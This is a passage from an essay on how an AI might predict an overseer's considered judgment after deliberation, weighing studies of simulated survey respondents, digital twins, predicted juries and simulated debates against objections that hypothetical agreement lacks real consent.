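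Yudkowsky accepted that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish, even after extrapolation. As a check, Arbital suggests also extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately, to be used only to approve or reject what the AI had worked out for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the second result was also rejected, the AI would shut down.

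An overseer could use a simpler version of this check, in which buyers and sellers draft the rule and she can only accept or reject it. This would give buyers and sellers a real share in the decision. The AI would follow a rule she finds acceptable, though perhaps not the one she would have written.

### Present but unheard

Affected people may join the discussion and still have little influence. In the research on gender mentioned earlier, the bias against women depended on both the number of women in the group and the decision rule, plausibly because a majority can ignore a few people whose votes it doesn't need, but not people who can block the decision. That research doesn't establish that the same is true of car buyers, but if it is, putting one buyer on a panel of lawyers that decides by majority vote would be a poor arrangement. The overseer could invite more buyers, or require her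 advisers to agree unanimously on a summary of the discussion.

If a group has only one buyer, that buyer's experience may also come up only once because nobody else there shares it, like the tester's warning about messages in a second language.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people can legitimately have more influence if they give better reasons and others accept those reasons after thinking about them. They object to influence that comes from charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats or belonging to a powerful group. A lawyer can legitimately influence the overseer by showing that accidents like the buyer's are rare, but not by sounding more confident than the buyer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they can't measure illegitimate influence precisely, but would ban or counteract it where possible.

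Equal speaking turns help, but a practised campaigner can say much more in 45 seconds than a nervous buyer. Buyers could meet separately beforehand to prepare, as some researchers recommend for marginalized groups. After the discussion, the overseer could show each buyer her notes privately and ask what is missing. If a buyer says she left out the inspection he couldn't afford, she can still consider it before she settles on a number.

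## Predicted participants and the legitimacy of a discussion that never took place

An overseer can phone a nervous buyer to ask what he left out, but an AI that only predicts the overseer's considered judgment also has to predict what the buyer, and everyone else she would have talked to, would say. Whichever pool of co-deliberators is chosen, these predictions may be inaccurate, and even an accurate prediction of what a person would say may not count as that person taking part.

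If the AI mispredicts the co-deliberators' views, it also mispredicts where the overseer ends up. Suppose she starts at 6 and gives her co-deliberators a weight of 0.4. If they would really average 5, she finishes at 5.6 and the AI should lean towards telling. If the AI wrongly predicts an average of 4, it predicts that she will finish at 5.2 and keeps the seller's secret.

### Predicting what people think now

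The usual method is to give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions from two national surveys to 640 invented Koreans with varied backgrounds. Their answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points from those of matching groups of real people. For example, all of them preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. In 110 comparisons of which of two real groups supported a policy more, the model was right in 49 and wrong in 51. None of the other five models tested was right in a majority.

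The predictions also varied less than real people's answers. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices at most 8% of the time, whereas two invented people did so 46 to 47% of the time. If the public were split between people who answer 2 and people who answer 8 on the car question, a model might predict a group of people who all answer 5. The average would be right, but the overseer wouldn't hear either side's case.

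Models can do better on questions similar to those in their training data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that an AI model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model. Those questions came from families of surveys that the AI model had trained on, but there is no long record of polling on whether an AI should expose a lying car seller.

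Another approach is to tell the model more about each person. In the best-known early attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The original version reported that a model given someone's interview could match that person's survey answers 85% as well as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later. A startup based on the work later raised $100 million.

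In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" from people's answers to over 500 questions, then tested them on new questions, comparing 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale. The twins scored 74.8%, models that knew only each person's demographics scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of the outcomes, and the twins were less accurate for people with less education or income.

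Some of the twins' errors would matter for the car question. They rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive than the real people did, so an overseer who consulted them might underestimate how much users mind an AI informing on them. Peng and colleagues also calculate that the twins' average estimated the real average about as well as a sample of ten people would, so on a new question the overseer might do just as well by asking ten people.

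Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both a person's interview and their other survey answers, it matched 72.8% of the answers it had to predict. People matched 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks, and always guessing the most common answer matched 59.3%. The predicted answers had 70% of the spread of the real ones when the model knew only demographics, and 87% when it knew more. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, which was also the gap in people's own consistency. However, using interviews alone widened the accuracy gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, and knowing more about people didn't help predict their choices in games played for money.

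These results are much better than those of Peng and colleagues. The newer model and the interviews may both have helped. But a standard survey about politics, religion and family mostly asks about things people already have opinions about. With an AI that exposes its users, the model would have to predict opinions that most people haven't formed yet.

### Choosing a predicted jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets a designer choose whose predicted opinions count. Its example is software that decides whether an online comment is toxic. Such software usually learns from many people's ratings and follows something like the majority view. Jury Learning instead predicts how each rater would rate a new comment. The designer specifies who should fill 12 jury seats by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The program then draws 100 juries that fit, predicts each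 member's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

Jury Learning reduced the average error in predicting a person's rating from 0.90 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4. A version that knew only which groups people belonged to had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating them as individuals. Jury Learning also made the errors more equal between groups. The standard software's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while Jury Learning's was 0.65 and 0.62.

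Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and could analyse 16 of them. The moderators gave non-White people a share of jury seats 2.9 times their share of the original ratings. On average, the juries reversed the standard software's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed on these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

Some of the verdicts in the 13.6% may have changed because the predictions improved, rather than because of the choice of jury. Jury Learning was more accurate than the standard software even when both predicted the average of the same raters. Comparing two differently composed juries under the same model would isolate the effect of their composition.

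The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the predicted buyers all give 8 on the car question and the predicted sellers all give 4. A jury of five buyers and seven sellers averages 5.67, so the AI leans towards telling. Replacing one buyer with a seller lowers the average to 5.33, and the AI leans towards keeping quiet. Seeing this would show an overseer that her answer depended on the choice of one juror.

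But the predicted jurors never talk to one another, and Gordon and colleagues say they didn't try to model a jury's deliberation. Their method can predict how 12 people would vote on arrival, which may differ from how they would vote after a week of discussion.

### Predicting how someone would argue and change

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compared real and simulated discussions. They put 2,788 Americans into groups of four, and each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics. Everyone chatted with each of the other three for a few minutes and privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after. The researchers then gave language models each person's demographics, starting opinion, reasons and first public post, and had the models simulate the rest of the discussion.

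The simulated people agreed with one another too readily. The typical spread of private opinions shrank by 0.10 points within real groups, but by 0.34 within groups simulated by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. One real participant, who distrusted the mainstream news, started at 1 and was still calling it very biased in the last round. His simulated counterpart said he had changed his mind and finished at 6. Training the model on other groups' conversations reduced the shrinkage to 0.06 and kept the simulated man at 1. Training can therefore correct some of the fault, at least for discussions that last under half an hour.

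Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to write the criticism a particular person would make of a draft group statement. In their data, small groups of British participants wrote opinions, an AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, and each participant criticized the draft before the mediator revised it. The researchers argue that a good representative needn't use the person's words, as long as the group reaches an equally acceptable result.

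When Jarrett and colleagues replaced the criticisms with ones from their best-trained models, people's estimated agreement with the revised statement hardly changed. But a test based on results can be too easy to pass. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, another AI model judged the revised statements about equally close to the original, however weak the replacement was. The researchers think this is probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. A poor prediction of a lone buyer on a panel of lawyers could pass this test because the panel would have ignored the real buyer too.

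Other researchers have used real deliberative polls as a benchmark. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models a balanced policy briefing and the demographics of participants in America in One Room. The real participants' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. With GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.50, with three other models it fell by between 1.04 and 1.42, and with DeepSeek V3 it barely changed. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with each model, more than three times as much as among the real participants.

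This comparison has weaknesses. The real participants also spent a weekend talking to one another, while the simulated ones only read, and newer models have since replaced the five tested. But Jang and colleagues found similar problems with models as recent as GPT-6. Their test used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the arguments and 59.2% after three days together. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from real people's records and had them read summaries and debate in groups of six. Their support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended between 31% and 49%. Every model therefore predicted that the panel would oppose resuming construction, but the real panel supported it.

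The simulation was cruder than the real event, with no experts to question and only five facts about each person. A more worrying result comes from Jang and colleagues' other debates, on the survey questions. Five of the six models ended in nearly the same place whether or not the simulated people could see one another's contributions. The simulated people exchanged arguments and often changed sides, but much of that change would have happened if each had been talking alone.

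This weakens one possible test of how much the choice of co-deliberators matters, which is to rerun a model of the overseer with different co-deliberators. If her predicted self hardly responds to the others, it will reach the same answer with privacy campaigners as with consumer advocates. The AI might then conclude that the choice makes no difference, when the model just can't detect one. A model like the one that agreed too readily would instead exaggerate the effect.

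Researchers have therefore tested predictions of present opinion much more thoroughly than predictions of how opinions will change. The tests of change cover half-hour chats, a briefing, and a poll with only group-level results for its later stages. They don't follow particular people through weeks of argument, as a prediction of the overseer's reflection would have to.

Simulated discussions may still be a useful source of arguments. As they debated, the simulated Koreans nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons on both sides. An overseer can examine an argument without knowing whether any real person would have made it. Jang and colleagues consider this use promising, but they couldn't check whether the arguments reflected those of real people.

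### Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

Suppose the predictions became perfect, and a model correctly reported that the man selling his car would have accepted a rule of 7 after a week of discussion. He might still object that he never accepted it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in a 1973 essay about John Rawls, who had argued that just principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". His argument runs roughly as follows:

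1. When someone actually agrees to terms, the agreement is itself a reason to hold them to those terms, even if the terms turn out badly for them.
2. Someone who merely would have agreed hasn't done anything that could supply this reason.
3. So if it is fair to impose the terms, something other than the person's agreement must make it fair.

In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't give anyone the right to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

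Defenders of hypothetical agreement can accept all this and claim something more modest:

1. People often reject fair terms because they are misinformed or expect to gain from unfair ones.
2. A well-designed hypothetical discussion removes these causes of disagreement.
3. If people with opposed interests would all accept a rule in such a discussion, the rule probably treats each of them reasonably.
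4. People have some reason to go along with reasonable rules, whether or not they agreed to them.

Dworkin allowed for this use. He imagined poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One of them, who expects to win, refuses to abandon the hand. The others might tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed it beforehand. They mean that the solution is so obviously fair that only someone who stood to lose by it would object, not that he made a promise.

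On this view, a hypothetical agreement is evidence that a rule is reasonable, so it is no more reliable than the prediction behind it. Somebody also has to choose the conditions of the discussion, as with a real mini-public. The seller can fairly ask to see the reasons that persuaded his predicted self. Good reasons count in favour of the rule even if the prediction was wrong.

One advantage of a predicted mini-public is that the AI could predict millions of citizens instead of drawing 150, so nobody's view would be missing through bad luck in the draw. But part of a real lottery's claim to legitimacy is that the seller could have been chosen, and a predicted mini-public gives nobody that chance. Real members can also complain that the briefing is slanted, or insist on discussing something the organizers hadn't considered. A predicted member can do this only if the model predicts it. A predicted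 mini-public can therefore give the overseer evidence about what the public would think, but it doesn't have the standing of a real one.

Prediction does even less for stakeholders, because people affected by a decision have a claim to influence it, not just to have their views estimated. Suppose a model predicts that buyers would settle for 7. Real buyers might have held out for 9, perhaps unreasonably, and a veto would have entitled them to do so. If a model uses the veto for them, whoever built the model holds that power. The model may also lack the information that made a buyer worth inviting, such as how the friendly seller made him feel rude for wanting an inspection. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls this problem "simulation without participation" and warns that institutions may prefer simulated people because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist.

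### Asking real people afterwards

The overseer could use predictions to draft a rule and then ask real people to ratify it. Ratifying a rule takes much less time than a week of discussion, so she could ask many more people. Jarrett and colleagues likewise regard people's own endorsement as the firmest basis for calling a model their representative, and they don't offer their models as a substitute for human accountability.

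She shouldn't treat silence as approval, though. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a website where an AI agent learns a user's views and then takes part in discussions for them. Users can change anything their agent has written, and a weekly email directs them to something the agent may have got wrong. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised an opinion.

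Many users probably didn't check what their agents wrote. Accurate agents would have left them little to correct, but opinions that agents wrote without interviewing the user on the topic resembled one another more than those that followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. When a user does make a change, Low and colleagues can't tell whether the agent misrepresented the user or the user changed their mind. An overseer would do better to require an explicit yes or no from each person, and to ask anyone who says no which of these happened.

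A vote can also test the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of buyers and sellers would approve the rule, but only 55 of 100 chosen at random do. Chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than 8 votes, so the gap must have another cause. The prediction may be wrong, or it may be right about what people would think after a discussion they haven't had. To find out which, the overseer could randomly choose half of the voters to discuss the rule before voting. If 80% of that half approve, the prediction was probably right, and she then has to decide whether to follow the people who have discussed the rule or those who haven't.

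Ratification solves only part of the problem. Voters can accept or reject a rule, but someone else wrote it, and they may accept it because they fear having no rule at all. A yes vote is actual agreement, so it answers Dworkin's objection for the people who cast one, but not for those who vote no or for someone who buys a car next year and never had a vote.

### Talking to the person who lost

Ratification also requires the people in power to ask for it, and they might not need to. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob compete through their AI systems while slowly working out how to treat each other. The competition may end before they reach an agreement, and the winner then has much less reason to make one.

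Christiano suggests that if Alice wins, she could wait until technology is far more advanced and then simulate Bob as he would have been if he had won. If she did this carefully enough, she would be unable to tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how generous to be to her. The simulated Bob would be equally unsure, so the two could negotiate almost as if the competition were still undecided.

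A simple calculation shows why this might make Alice generous. Suppose she thinks either of them is equally likely to have won, and she values a share of the world's resources at the square root of its percentage. If the winner keeps everything, she has an even chance of 10 or 0, averaging 5. An equal split guarantees her about 7.1. But if twice as much is always twice as good to her, both arrangements are worth the same, and her ignorance gives her no selfish reason to share.

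Her uncertainty also depends on her beliefs about Bob, because if she is confident that he would never have run such a simulation, she can infer that she is the real winner. The simulated Bob would have to be extremely accurate, far more so than models that can't reproduce a panel's opinion of two reactors. If he were detailed enough to wonder whether he was real, he might have interests of his own and count as a participant. A discussion would then have taken place, but the Bob who lost would have had no part in it.

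Christiano also mentions an arrangement that involves the real Bob. Before the competition ends, the two could agree to divide resources later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result. The terms would still come from a hypothetical agreement, but both would actually have consented to follow the prediction. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* includes a similar step, in which someone who trusts the set-up lets a simulated copy make the final choice of values.

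Christiano finds these ideas weird and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Still, early consent could work in more ordinary cases. The overseer can authorize an AI to act on its prediction of her judgment, and the man selling his car could accept the use of predicted sellers when he signs up for the AI. The buyer is harder to include because he may not know that an AI is writing the messages he receives.
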